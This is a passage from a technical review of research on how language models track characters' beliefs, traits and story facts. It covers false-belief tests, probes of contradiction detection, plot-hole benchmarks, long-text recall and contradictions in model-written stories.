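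In another version, a container in the freezer holds ice cream but is labelled "jam". Anna, who has never seen it before, reads the label and is delighted. The model has to say what she loves eating, and the correct answer is jam. Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 90% of these tasks. In 2023 Tomer Ullman made the container transparent, so that Anna could see the ice cream, but GPT-3.5 still gave "jam" a probability of 95%. In a systematic test by other researchers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each right only 18.8% of the time on such stories.

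One explanation is that the models had learned the standard stories. In the best-known false-belief story, Sally leaves a toy on a bed, and Anne hides it under the bed while Sally is away. Getachew and Saparov (2025), in *Language Models Might Not Understand You*, found that GPT-4 and the reasoning model R1 always solved this story. When asked about one character's belief in randomly generated stories of the same length, GPT-4 scored 75% and R1 87%. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) review the wider literature in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*. They say that models commonly show some sensitivity to what characters believe, but less than people do, and that small changes to the stories disrupt this sensitivity.

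Newer models cope with most of those changes. Ullman's stories are public and may be in recent training data, so in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote two new stories for each of seven kinds of alteration. They tested GPT-5, R1, Grok 3 mini and Claude, and ran Claude both with and without written reasoning before its answer. Claude got full marks on ten of the fourteen stories with reasoning, but averaged 70% on the same ten without it.

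In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and writes the label himself. He then reads "nike shoes" on the label. Claude without reasoning answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When de Haan and colleagues asked why, it changed its answer and pointed out that Jake had packed the toys and written the label. The researchers gave half marks in such cases. The model evidently had the information it needed but didn't use it the first time. Such inconsistency would be a serious defect in a long story, where no follow-up question would prompt a correction.

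Almost every model failed the other four stories. In one, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude answered that Adu would look on the chest, and described the story as a classic false-belief task. De Haan and colleagues marked this wrong, presumably because Adu would see at once that a flower left *on* a chest was gone. All five model settings scored zero on both stories of this type, and only GPT-5 earned even half marks on another difficult type. With two stories per type, the scores are too coarse for comparing models, but it is striking that all five settings failed on the same alteration.

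Rivière and colleagues took a different approach and studied how the ability develops during training. They used OLMo 2 and Pythia because the developers of both have released copies from many points in training. Their 192 stories varied whether David saw the wine being moved, and whether the final sentence mentioned his belief ("David thinks the wine is in the") or only what he did ("David looks for the wine in the"). For each story they computed

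log₂ (probability of the original location / probability of the new location).

A positive value means that the model favours the garage, which is right if David did not see the move. If he saw it, the value should be negative.

Pythia models stayed at chance at every size, probably because they were trained on at most about a tenth as much text as OLMo 2. The OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved late in their main training. But when David had missed the move, they beat chance only if the sentence contained "thinks", and did worse than chance if it contained "looks for". The word "thinks" also raised the probability they gave to the garage when David had watched Marta move the wine, although the garage was then the wrong answer. So part of their success seems to come from a shortcut, treating "thinks" as a sign that somebody is mistaken. Later training improved the 13-billion-parameter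 model's answers to the "looks for" stories but left this bias in place.

Rivière and colleagues then asked the 13-billion-parameter model simpler questions about the same stories. It generally learned to report where the wine started and ended before it learned to handle David's belief, and it was better at reporting the locations. We would expect this order if knowing the facts of a scene helps with working out what people believe about it. The model could also say that Marta had moved the wine, but when asked who had first put it in the garage, it tended to choose Marta, although David had done it.

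The model also made mistakes about what Marta believed. She moved the wine herself, so she always knows where it is, but the model favoured the garage when the sentence began "Marta thinks", especially if David had missed the move. David's ignorance had affected the model's answer about Marta. A standard false-belief test would have missed this failure of binding because it only covers the character who was out of the room. The result shows that a model can be right about one character's belief while confusing who did what. A 13-billion-parameter model is small by current standards, though, so the largest models may or may not share the problem.

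### Predicting what a character will do

A model of a character should also connect beliefs and desires with actions. If it predicts that Mary will refuse the burger because she dislikes meat, then seeing her refuse it should make the model more confident that she dislikes meat. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o's predictions of actions are consistent with the beliefs and desires it infers from actions.

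In the first set of stories by Muchovej and colleagues, Jason stands in the corner of a room next to a closed box. A covered basket is about fifty steps away, in the opposite corner. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. The prompt gives the actual contents, what Jason believes they are, and whether he likes apples, oranges or both. For each of the 243 possible combinations, the researchers asked GPT-4o which container Jason would open.

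The actual contents shouldn't matter, because Jason can't see them. He should open the nearby box unless he believes that it holds only fruit he dislikes and that the basket holds something he likes. Under this rule he opens the box 85% of the time. GPT-4o's answers matched this rule more closely than simpler rules that left out his beliefs, his tastes or the walk to the basket. On this test alone, GPT-4o appeared to model Jason fairly well.

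The second set of stories had the same logical structure but took place at a film festival. One two-hour film starts in five minutes and another in ninety, so the character can't see both. Each film is an action film, a romance or a mixture. Waiting replaces walking, and each fruit story has exactly one matching film story. GPT-4o's predictions again agreed best with the full rule, though less closely than before. Its predictions for the fruit stories correlated only moderately with those for the matching film stories (0.48, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

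Muchovej and colleagues also reversed the task. They told GPT-4o what the character did and asked what he believed or liked. The correlation between the two worlds was 0.78 for beliefs but only 0.18 for likes and dislikes, and it was 0.39 when GPT-4o had to infer both together.

Some of this difference could be reasonable, since a person might walk fifty steps for an orange but not wait 85 more minutes for a romance. Muchovej and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a rule-based model of human judgement, so their results don't show how closely real people's answers would match between the two worlds. But reluctance to wait seems unlikely to explain a correlation as low as 0.18 on its own.

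A third test avoids this problem by comparing answers within a single world. Suppose Jason believes the box holds only apples and the basket only oranges, and he walks to the basket. He probably dislikes apples. If a model infers instead that he likes both fruits, researchers can put that inference into a new prompt and ask what he will do. A model that follows the rule will predict that he will walk to the box, which contradicts the original story, where he walked to the basket.

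The researchers used two measures of this kind of consistency. The stricter one used Bayes' rule to calculate what GPT-4o's own action predictions implied about the character's mind:

P(m | a, n) ∝ P(a, n | m) · P(m)

Here *m* is the mental state to infer, *a* is the action and *n* stands for the other mental states. They compared the result with what GPT-4o said when asked directly. The looser measure only required that GPT-4o, given an inferred mental state, predict the action that had happened. A model with eccentric ideas about people could pass this test as long as it applied them consistently. GPT-4o fell short on both measures in both worlds.

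This is evidence for the fragmented kind of model described in the previous section. The main limitation is that Muchovej and colleagues tested only one model, a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. They also read its answers from next-token probabilities, and de Haan and colleagues' results for Claude suggest that written reasoning could change the results. The same prompts would be easy to run on a 2026 model, and the looser measure would probably be the most informative because it doesn't require the model to reason as people do.

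*SimpleToM* (2024) tested whether models can apply a character's mental state as well as name it. Suppose a hotel kitchen fries its vegetable patties in beef fat, and nobody has told Mary. A tester could ask whether Mary knows about the fat, whether she will eat the patties, and whether it was reasonable of her to eat them. The first question asks for her state of mind, and the other two require the model to apply it. The paper used questions like these about many short everyday stories and reports a "jarring gap" between naming and applying in the leading models of the time. Results also varied greatly by type of situation.

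If a model says that Mary doesn't know about the fat but predicts that she will send back the patties, it has the right information and doesn't use it. In Harding's terms, a probe for what Mary knows might succeed while the condition of use fails, at least for this task. So asking what a character knows or believes is a poor substitute for asking what she does next.

Some newer evidence comes from games. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play an employee who chooses each round whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. When asked only for its move, GPT-4.1 earned an average of 18.5 points per round. When it was asked instead to predict the employer's choice, and the best reply to that prediction was used as its move, it earned 27.8, not significantly different from people's results.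 GPT-4.1 could therefore make useful predictions that it didn't act on unless the prompt asked for them.

GPT-5 did about as well as people in this game without the extra prompt. In rock-paper-scissors, it adapted to more and less sophisticated opponents and did better than the human participants. This suggests that the gap had narrowed by 2025, at least in games. But a player gets feedback about the opponent after every round, whereas a reader may have only one sentence about Mary's diet.

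### Poor physical knowledge and awkward questions

Some of these failures might have little to do with characters. A model trained only on text may not have learned that people can see through transparent containers. Or it may have learned this but still answer wrongly because the question has an unusual form. Keller and Eisenmann attribute many of the errors on Ullman's stories to limited knowledge of the world.

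In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty, Bergen and colleagues (2024) tested this by spelling out one missing step at a time. They used fourteen scenarios like the one about Anna and the ice cream, and ran each version twenty times per model. There were two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| What the story says | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
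|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the transparent container | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She looks and recognises what the label says | not tested | 27% |
| She looks and visualises what is inside | not tested | 56% |

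Explaining what "transparent" means made no difference, so the errors probably didn't come from not knowing the word. Saying that Anna looked at the container helped somewhat, and GPT-4 improved much more when the story also said that she recognised the contents. The last two rows show that this wasn't just because the sentence was longer or mentioned something in Anna's mind. GPT-4 seems to have missed the step from seeing a thing to knowing what it is. That step requires an understanding of people at least as much as of physics, so these results give Keller and Eisenmann's reading limited support.

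They also don't show that GPT-4 was only matching familiar stories. Once the text said what Anna recognised, GPT-4 could usually infer what she loved eating, even though the added text didn't bring the story any closer to the standard version. The same step may cause the errors on De Haan and colleagues' flower story, where Adu has to see the bare chest and conclude that the flower has gone. Adding a sentence that says Adu does this would test that explanation. Pi and colleagues also mention an earlier finding that people do relatively badly on the transparent-container stories, perhaps because readers wonder why Anna would bother with the label if she can see the ice cream.

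A model's accuracy can depend heavily on the form of the question. Drożdż and Heilbron's base models, which had no training in following instructions, did no better than chance when asked to name an object's location in one word, but they often gave the correct continuation a higher probability. Training OLMo 2 to follow instructions raised its accuracy on the direct questions by up to 52.4 percentage points but didn't improve its choice between continuations. The 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on these choices fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. A model can therefore have the relevant information and still answer a direct question wrongly. The form of the question doesn't explain the confusion about Marta, though, because Rivière and colleagues also compared the probabilities of continuations.

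To separate beliefs from the events that cause them, Getachew and Saparov asked models pairs of questions with the same answer. Their program generates stories in which characters walk from room to room for 100 events. One question might be "Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?" The matching question doesn't mention thoughts, only where Alice went when Bob and Charlie were in the same room as her. If models failed only because they lost track of who went where, they should do equally badly on both questions.

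GPT-4, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Flash and the Qwen 3.5 models, which Getachew and Saparov had queried by the end of May 2026, all did worse on the belief question. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 were only 9 percentage points apart on it, despite two years of development between them. A third version of the story replaced the people with objects that somebody moves around. This made little difference to how well the GPT and Qwen models did, so the presence of people wasn't the difficulty.

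Awkward wording seems unlikely to be the explanation here too. Other prompts and strategies made no significant difference. Rewriting the sentences in more natural language noticeably lowered GPT-4's accuracy in only one of three settings, and only for some versions of the story. Twelve students who answered belief questions about such stories averaged 96%.

However, the belief question doesn't only add a mention of beliefs. It also requires the model to work out which meeting counts, which the plain question specifies. Some of the errors suggest that this search is a large part of the difficulty. GPT-4 most often replied that there wasn't enough information, and R1 often ran out of space while reconstructing the story. When the models named a wrong room, they most often chose the one where the characters had first met. The reasoning model o3-mini made this mistake especially often when the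 question involved one character's belief about another's belief. One would expect this kind of error from retrieval on demand, when attention finds the right people but the wrong scene.

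## Contradiction tests taken from research on human readers

Asking a model where David thinks the wine is may prompt it to work out something it hadn't represented before. Psychologists have the same problem with people, because asking readers about Mary's diet makes them search their memory of the story. One way to avoid this is to time how long people take to read a single sentence, without asking them anything.

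### How the method works with people

Jason Albrecht and Edward O'Brien published the method in 1993. Early in a story, the reader learns either that Mary is a health nut who has been a strict vegetarian for ten years or that she has never worried about her diet. After some filler, Mary orders a cheeseburger and fries in the *target sentence*. This sentence is the same in both versions, so a difference in reading time has to come from the earlier passage.

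The filler gives the trait time to drop out of the reader's short-term memory. The target sentence also fits the sentences just before it, since people in restaurants order food. A reader who checked each sentence only against the previous few would therefore read both versions at the same speed. According to de Langis and colleagues, Albrecht and O'Brien found that people noticed the conflict immediately. *Learning from texts* extends the method to information from a separate text. It treats slower reading of a conflicting sentence as evidence that earlier information becomes active again during later sentences.

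Readers can reactivate information about a character without updating it. Richter and Singer (2017) reserve the word *updating* for cases where new information forces a reader to alter the existing situation model, not just add to it. In 1998, O'Brien and others introduced a third version of the stories, the *qualified* version, in which Mary's friend Joan has overheard people at a party discussing a strict vegetarian and wrongly assumed that they meant Mary. The cheeseburger no longer contradicts the story, but de Langis and colleagues report that such explanations remove only part of people's difficulty. If readers replaced the old description of Mary's diet, the difficulty should disappear. It seems that the old description comes back to mind along with the correction, so retrieval probably plays a part in human reading too.

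The filler is much less of an obstacle for a transformer, because attention can still reach the word "vegetarian". A model that reacts to the cheeseburger has used the earlier passage somehow, but the reaction alone doesn't show whether it retrieved that information only when it reached the cheeseburger or maintained it throughout.

### The cheeseburger study

De Langis and colleagues took 18 pairs of stories from Rizzella and O'Brien's *When Prospective Information Conflicts with Current Information* (2024) and wrote seven more with help from Claude and feedback from psychologists. They gave all 25 pairs to six open models. Four were ordinary chat models, Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 at 7 and 72 billion. The other two, Qwen3-8B and a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, write out their reasoning before they answer.

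In place of reading time, the researchers measured the *perplexity* of the target sentence, which is higher the less the model expected the words. For a target sentence *t* of *n* tokens after an earlier passage *s*, it is

PPL(t | s) = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log P(tᵢ | s, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity of 6 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. They also trained linear probes to tell coherent from incoherent stories, using the activations at the last token of the target sentence and, separately, at the last token of the story. They kept both versions of a story in the same part of the data, so no probe was trained on one version and tested on the other. Finally, they asked each model to rate the story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variants of the prompt. The percentages in the table show how often each measure separated the two kinds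 of story.

| Model | Perplexity, target sentence | Probe, target sentence | Probe, end of story | Coherence rating | Mean rating, coherent and incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 85% | 67% | 59% | 6.26 and 6.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88% | 94% | 82% | 77% | 6.47 and 4.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69% | 80% | 68% | 72% | 6.63 and 6.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 83% | 96% | 82% | 71% | 6.21 and 5.53 |
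| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85% | 85% | 60% | 52% | 6.17 and 5.97 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 84% | 63% | 74% | 6.17 and 5.00 |

The contradiction affected perplexity, the measure closest to the one used with human readers, in all six models. The models' ratings were much worse at detecting it. Most models rated a story about a vegetarian eating a cheeseburger nearly the same as the version without the conflict, and true-or-false questions didn't help. Ratings of the stories' quality differed even less, by 0.39 points at most.

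The ratings may understate what the models detected. One of the three basic prompts asked the model to "rate the quality of the story" on a scale from poor to high coherence, which mixes quality with coherence. It is also unclear how much one strange order should lower the rating of an otherwise sensible story, and the study has no human ratings for comparison. *Validation of illustrated texts* describes a cleaner procedure, in which people judged whether each sentence was consistent with everything before it. A model could do the same task.

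De Langis and colleagues conclude that reasoning didn't substantially improve the ratings. That is true of the Llama model, but Qwen3-8B's ratings for the two kinds of story differed by more than a point, while Qwen 2.5 7B's were almost the same. Qwen3 is also a newer model, so reasoning may not be the cause. Its written reasoning contained false alarms. In one story, Bill does extra workouts before and after his walks, and the model wrote that this was "a bit odd", although nothing in the story conflicts with it.

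### Incoherent or only unexpected

The two main versions of the stories can't rule out surface consistency, because only the incoherent one includes the passage about a vegetarian. In the December 2025 preprint, the researchers said their data couldn't separate incoherent events from merely unexpected ones. The final version, which they presented at the EACL conference in March 2026, adds the qualified stories to separate the two. These stories are also a rough test of binding, since they mention a strict vegetarian who isn't Mary.

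Probes separated incoherent from coherent stories with 80% to 92% accuracy in this experiment, but incoherent from qualified stories with only 41% to 64%. These figures come from the best layer in each model, which slightly inflates them. De Langis and colleagues infer that the models may be following learned expectations about stories instead of building a situation model. In the preprint, they reported a "high" separation of the two kinds of story in the models' internal states, but they softened this to "some separation" in the final version.

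In a third comparison, probes distinguished qualified stories from coherent ones with 43% to 54% accuracy, which is no better than guessing. This makes the results harder to interpret. If the activations only reflected surprise, and the cheeseburger was still surprising after the correction, the probes should have separated the two kinds of story easily. Perhaps the correction worked in some stories and not in others, or worked only partly, as it does with people. A pattern like that would be hard to detect with so few examples. The result is good evidence that the models don't have one clear signal for "this contradicts the story", but it doesn't show that the correction had no effect on them.

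### The weak signal at the end

By the last token of the story, the probes had lost much of their accuracy, particularly in the smaller models, possibly because the models lose information about the contradiction as they process more text. De Langis and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 70B, which had the best ratings, also had the highest probe accuracy at the end. But it tied with Qwen 2.5 72B, whose ratings separated the stories slightly less often than those of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen.

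Their alternative explanation is that the model doesn't copy the information to later tokens but can still retrieve it from the target sentence through attention. This seems at least as likely. Tim's story ends with him locking the door and leaving, and predicting the next word there hardly requires a record that something was wrong earlier. The probe also reads the activations before anyone has asked about coherence. If this explanation is right, the signal should reappear at the tokens of the question or just before the answer, and blocking attention to the target sentence should remove it. The poor ratings are some evidence that the model can't easily access the information, though a badly worded question could also have produced them.

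A weak signal at the end is also little evidence about how the model represents Mary, because the probes tested for incoherence in the story, not for her diet. A model could keep an accurate record that she is a vegetarian who once ate a cheeseburger without any general marker of an incoherent story, or it could register the contradiction and retain nothing else about her. The human experiments don't establish what a good reader should retain either, because reading times on the target sentence measure the reaction at that point, not at the end.

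### Traits and settings

Three of the researchers' collaborators sorted the stories into two groups. In 15 pairs, a character acts against an established trait, as Mary does, or like Kim, who loves dogs but hides from one. In the other ten, an event clashes with the setting. For example, the Smiths get caught in a rainstorm on holiday in the desert, and Tim dresses in old faded jeans for a formal restaurant.

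De Langis and colleagues report that the models reacted more strongly to the clashes with the setting. They suggest that a model has already learned from training that deserts are dry, but can learn that Kim loves dogs only from the story. If so, models detect contradictions mainly through general knowledge and are weaker at keeping track of a particular character. This would matter a great deal to whether they have a coherent internal model of characters, but there is little evidence for it.

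Incoherence raised perplexity by a similar ratio in the trait and setting stories. For the original 18 pairs, the perplexity of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 6.3 to 11.7 in the trait stories and from 16.0 to 31.3 in the setting stories. The second increase is larger in absolute terms, but both are close to a doubling. Ratios are the better comparison because perplexity is an inverse probability and the setting sentences were harder to predict even in the coherent versions. Across the six models, incoherence multiplied perplexity by 1.5 to 2.2 in the trait stories and by 1.5 to 2.1 in the setting stories, and two of the models had the larger ratio in the trait stories.

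That leaves the probes, which were more accurate on the setting stories. The ten setting pairs contain only 20 stories, so each story changes the accuracy by five percentage points. At 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is roughly 18 points either way for the setting stories and 14 for the trait stories. A later section discusses other controls that probes need.

The comparison with people is weaker still. In Rizzella and O'Brien's data, people took an average of 1,968 milliseconds to read the target sentence in setting stories and 1,914 in trait stories, which isn't a significant difference. But these averages don't isolate how much a *contradiction* slowed people down, which is what corresponds to the models' results. De Langis and colleagues didn't test this, because Rizzella and O'Brien were studying conflicts between a character's present and future, and not every participant read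 every combination. People do react to violations of general knowledge. In *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information*, they took an average of 3,764 milliseconds to read sentences that contradicted such knowledge and 3,349 to read sentences that agreed with it.

*Children's comprehension monitoring of multiple situational dimensions of a narrative* describes a better design. Every child read consistent and inconsistent stories about emotion, causation, time and space, with the relevant information either near the target or far from it. Giving the same stories to people and models would show whether models are especially weak on traits.

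The trait and setting groups also differ less than their labels imply. To detect either the cheeseburger or the rainstorm contradiction, a model has to combine a fact from the story with general knowledge, about beef in one case and deserts in the other. No model in the study had more than 72 billion parameters, and probes were most accurate on the two largest, so the results may not carry over to current frontier models.

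### Plot holes

The Mary stories are short, and psychologists wrote them to contain exactly one conflict. Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, built a test from fairy tales, myths and other old stories. They define a continuity error by taking the set *F* of everything that is true in a story. A statement φ in the story is an error if the rest implies that it is false:

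F without φ ⇒ not φ

They extend the definition to include what readers know about the world. The cheeseburger counts as a contradiction only under this extended definition, because the story need not say that cheeseburgers contain meat.

To create an error, a language model divided a story into three acts and picked a fact from the first, such as "Mary is a vegetarian." It then rewrote the whole story as if the fact were false. The researchers joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts, so Mary starts as a vegetarian but later behaves as if she had never been one. At least three people checked each result. The final set, FlawedFictions, has 207 flawed stories and 207 unedited ones, with an average length of 731 words. A second set has 200 fairy tales that average 2,703 words.

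Models had to say whether a story contained an error. For the location score, they also had to identify a sentence from each side of the contradiction. A system that always answers "no error" gets about 0.50 on both scores.

| | Short stories, accuracy | Short stories, location | Longer stories, accuracy | Longer stories, location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.76 | 0.68 | not tested | not tested |
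| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| o1, medium effort | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning in the prompt | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Comparison of sentence pairs | 0.53 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

The last row shows a smaller program that looks for two sentences that contradict each other when read in isolation. It failed almost completely, so detecting these errors takes more than comparing sentences out of context. The best model equalled the human score on the short stories, but that score came from nine English undergraduates judging 50 stories, which is a modest standard. On the longer stories, most models scored close to chance. More reasoning rarely helped much, and o3-mini's location score fell from 0.52 to 0.47 when its reasoning effort was raised from low to high.

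Models sometimes wrongly reported a contradiction when a character was bluffing or only pretending to be nice. They also miscounted how many characters were still alive. People rarely made these mistakes and mostly overlooked details instead. Someone who understands that a wolf is lying sees no contradiction between its kind words and its later behaviour, so these false alarms suggest that the models either didn't represent the character's aims or didn't use that representation.

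A language model rewrote parts of every flawed story, while the sound stories are unedited originals, so a system could score well by recognising the style of the edits. In *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2025) used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to raise Qwen 2.5 7B from 57% to 89% on the short stories. Another version, trained to shorten its reasoning, reached 85% while writing about eight tokens per story. The training may have brought out an ability the model already had, since the probes in the cheeseburger study suggest that models register conflicts without writing anything. But eight tokens are barely enough to name a contradiction, and the model may instead have learned to spot edited prose. Using the fully rewritten stories, in which Mary eats meat from the first act, as the sound ones would help to distinguish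 these explanations.

### Results for newer models

Models from 2026 do very well when the prompt lists the facts that a passage might contradict. In NC Bench's *Codex Violation Detection*, the model gets a list of facts about a fictional world and has to identify which details in a passage conflict with it. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 98%, and GPT-5.5 got a perfect score in a single run with ten entries in the list (NC Bench, 2026). NC Bench is a public leaderboard, which is a weaker source than a research paper. The test also doesn't require the model to form its own record of the characters, because the prompt supplies one.

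A program can also search a story for contradictions without keeping such a record. *Lost in Stories* (2026), which is mainly about contradictions in stories that models write, describes a checker built on OpenAI's o4-mini. The checker first collects passages about characters, time and other categories, then compares them in pairs. Because it is designed to retrieve passages on demand, it could find contradictions without a lasting model of the characters. A harder test would use contradictions that a reader has to infer, such as a story in which Mary asks in chapter one whether the soup contains chicken stock and enjoys a steak in chapter twenty.

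## Reading novels and writing long stories

In a novel, hundreds of pages can separate a fact about Mary from its first consequence, far more than in any of the stories described so far. The novel may also be in the model's training data, so the model may already have learned how it ends. Writing a long story is difficult in another way, because later chapters have to agree with details that the model generated in earlier ones.

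### Facts that share no words with the question

A model can find out which character is a vegetarian by searching the text for the word "vegetarian". *NoLiMa*, a 2025 test of reading in long texts, avoids such shared key words between the question and the answer. It adds one sentence to a long text assembled from books, for example that a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House. The model must then name the character who has been to Dresden, which requires the general knowledge that the opera house is there.

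GPT-4o answered correctly 99.3% of the time in short texts and 69.7% of the time in texts of 32,000 tokens, where most of the other models fell to less than half of their short-text accuracy. The inference is equally hard at both lengths, so the extra errors probably come from failing to find the sentence about where Yuki lives. This fits a model that looks up facts when asked better than one that keeps a running record of each character, because distance alone should matter little if the fact were already recorded. But a model has little reason to record such a passing remark, and a human reader might not remember it either.

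*PRELUDE* (2025) requires a fuller picture of a character, because the model must judge whether an invented backstory is compatible with a novel. For example, one chapter might say that Mary gave up meat when her brother was born, and another that he is eight years younger than she is. A backstory in which she wins a steak-eating contest at twenty would then contradict the novel, even though the novel never mentions a contest. In 88% of the items, the evidence comes from more than one part of the book. Models were more than 15% behind human readers. The gap grew to over 30% when the researchers also assessed the reasoning, because models often reached the right verdict for bad reasons.

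Newer models can find a stated fact in a very long text almost every time, but they often fail to keep track of changes. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested thirty models on texts of up to 512,000 tokens. At that length, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and the other leading commercial models tested scored almost perfectly on recall tests. But when the same models had to follow balls under cups that were being swapped, or count coins as they moved between piles, they often did no better than simple guessing strategies, and sometimes did worse.

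These tasks are harder than fiction in one way, since no novel moves its characters thousands of times. The researchers also told the models not to rely on code and limited how much they could write while reasoning. The tasks are easier in another way, because every change is explicit. They show that good recall in a 2026 model is weak evidence that the model keeps an up-to-date record, but they don't replace *NoLiMa* or *PRELUDE*.

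Another group of tasks in *LEAPS* is closer to personality. In one, a model reads many complete games by a chess player and predicts that player's next move in a new position. More games should make the player's style clearer, much as more scenes should make Mary's character clearer. Yet models generally did worse on these tasks when the texts were very long, although they sometimes improved at moderate lengths.

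Summaries show which parts of a whole novel a model treats as important. Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, had nine models summarise 150 novels, then matched each summary sentence to the chapters it describes. The models' summaries gave more weight to the end of the book than Wikipedia's plot summaries did. A summary written this way might report that Mary eats a steak in the last chapter but leave out the diet that made it remarkable. The model might still answer correctly if asked about her diet directly, so the omission doesn't show that it has lost the fact.

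### Famous characters

The novels in *Attention Flows* are out of copyright and probably in the models' training data, so Hicke and colleagues also asked the models for summaries from the title and author alone. They measured how much wording each summary shared with Wikipedia's, on a scale from 0 to 100. Summaries from the title and author averaged 3.6, and summaries from the full text averaged 4.2. Human summaries of two different novels scored 1.2 against each other. Some of the shared wording must be names of people and places, but a model that had never encountered the book couldn't have supplied those names.

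Memory of this kind can make a reading test meaningless. A model that answers correctly about Sherlock Holmes may have learned about him from other stories, reviews and school essays, and used nothing from the chapter it was given. Jiang and Ferraro (2026), in *Beyond Math*, tested how much this matters by replacing the names in scenes from television, films and novels with names from a different culture, so that Sheldon and Amy became Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang. The table gives scores out of 100 before and after the change.

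| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the work that a passage comes from | 98 → 40 | 94 → 24 | 96 → 32 |
| Guess who is speaking in a television scene | 78.2 → 32.0 | 61.4 → 31.9 | 60.8 → 29.7 |
| Identify people's roles in a crime series | 50.1 → 32.9 | 48.3 → 34.7 | 45.1 → 29.8 |
| Answer questions about scenes from *Friends* | 44.3 → 38.6 | 45.7 → 42.9 | 42.8 → 39.4 |
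| Infer a character's personality from a novel | 56 → 52 | 62 → 46 | 44 → 40 |

Among the tasks that test understanding of characters, scores fell most on guessing the speaker when the models worked without the original names. GPT-4o lost more than half its score, although the models had seemed good at recognising people by how they talk. Scores on personality fell less in two of the three models, perhaps because the passage itself contains more of the evidence. In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the original names but told the models to reason from relationships and personality instead of recalling the script. Accuracy at guessing the speaker fell by about 10%.

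Jiang and Ferraro conclude that the models relied heavily on word-for-word memory of the scripts. The results fit that explanation, but changing the names also prevents the use of legitimate knowledge about the characters. Someone who has watched every episode knows how Sheldon treats his friends, but can't use that knowledge if nothing identifies the speaker as Sheldon. People's accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points when the names changed, but this doesn't settle the question, because two of the three participants had never seen the series and had no such knowledge to begin with.

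A language model could therefore have a rich and coherent model of Sheldon that it accesses mainly through his name. That would still be a model of a character, but the language model would have learned it in training rather than built it while reading. To test whether a language model can build one from a text, researchers need characters it has never encountered, or at least familiar ones under new names.

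### Contradictions in stories that models write

Stories that a model writes largely avoid this problem, since most of their characters are new. ConStory-Bench, the test in *Lost in Stories*, has 2,000 prompts, most of which ask for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts give only a premise, while others supply an opening to continue, an outline to expand, or a beginning and an ending to connect.

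The test sorts contradictions into five categories: characterisation, factual details, timeline and plot, the rules and geography of the story's world, and narrative style. For each contradiction, the automatic checker described in the previous section quotes the two conflicting passages and explains the conflict. In one of its examples, Dorian has blue eyes, but eleven paragraphs later he and his twin have matching emerald eyes. In another, a narrator has been hitchhiking for a decade, but later says it has been about six years.

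To test the checker, the researchers had a language model write 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors. The checker found 550 of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. Two professional web novelists, who were paid to read carefully, each read all the stories and found less than a fifth of the errors on average.

Longer stories offer more chances for a contradiction, so the main measure is the number of errors per 10,000 words:

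errors per 10,000 words = number of errors ÷ (number of words ÷ 10,000)

*Lost in Stories* measures errors per 10,000 words, so an 8,000-word story with two errors scores 2 ÷ 0.8 = 2.5. The paper defines a model's score as the average of its stories' rates, but its worked example divides total errors by total words. The example has five stories of 8,000, 10,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 800 words, with two, three, one, zero and zero errors. Dividing the six errors by the total of 32,800 words gives the paper's result, 6 ÷ 3.28 = 1.83. Averaging the five rates (2.5, 3, 1.67, 0 and 0) gives 1.43. The average counts the 800-word story as much as the longest one, even though such a short story has little room for errors.

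This matters because the models wrote stories of very different lengths. The table shows a selection of the results, in errors per 10,000 words.

| Model | All errors | Factual details | Timeline and plot | Characterisation | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.113 | 0.061 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 9,050 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 0.224 | 0.128 | 0.017 | 8,929 |
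| GLM-4.6 | 0.528 | 0.184 | 0.102 | 0.015 | 4,949 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 0.163 | 0.440 | 0.036 | 1,241 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.300 | 0.630 | 0.311 | 0.016 | 3,227 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 1.079 | 1.050 | 0.133 | 1,442 |

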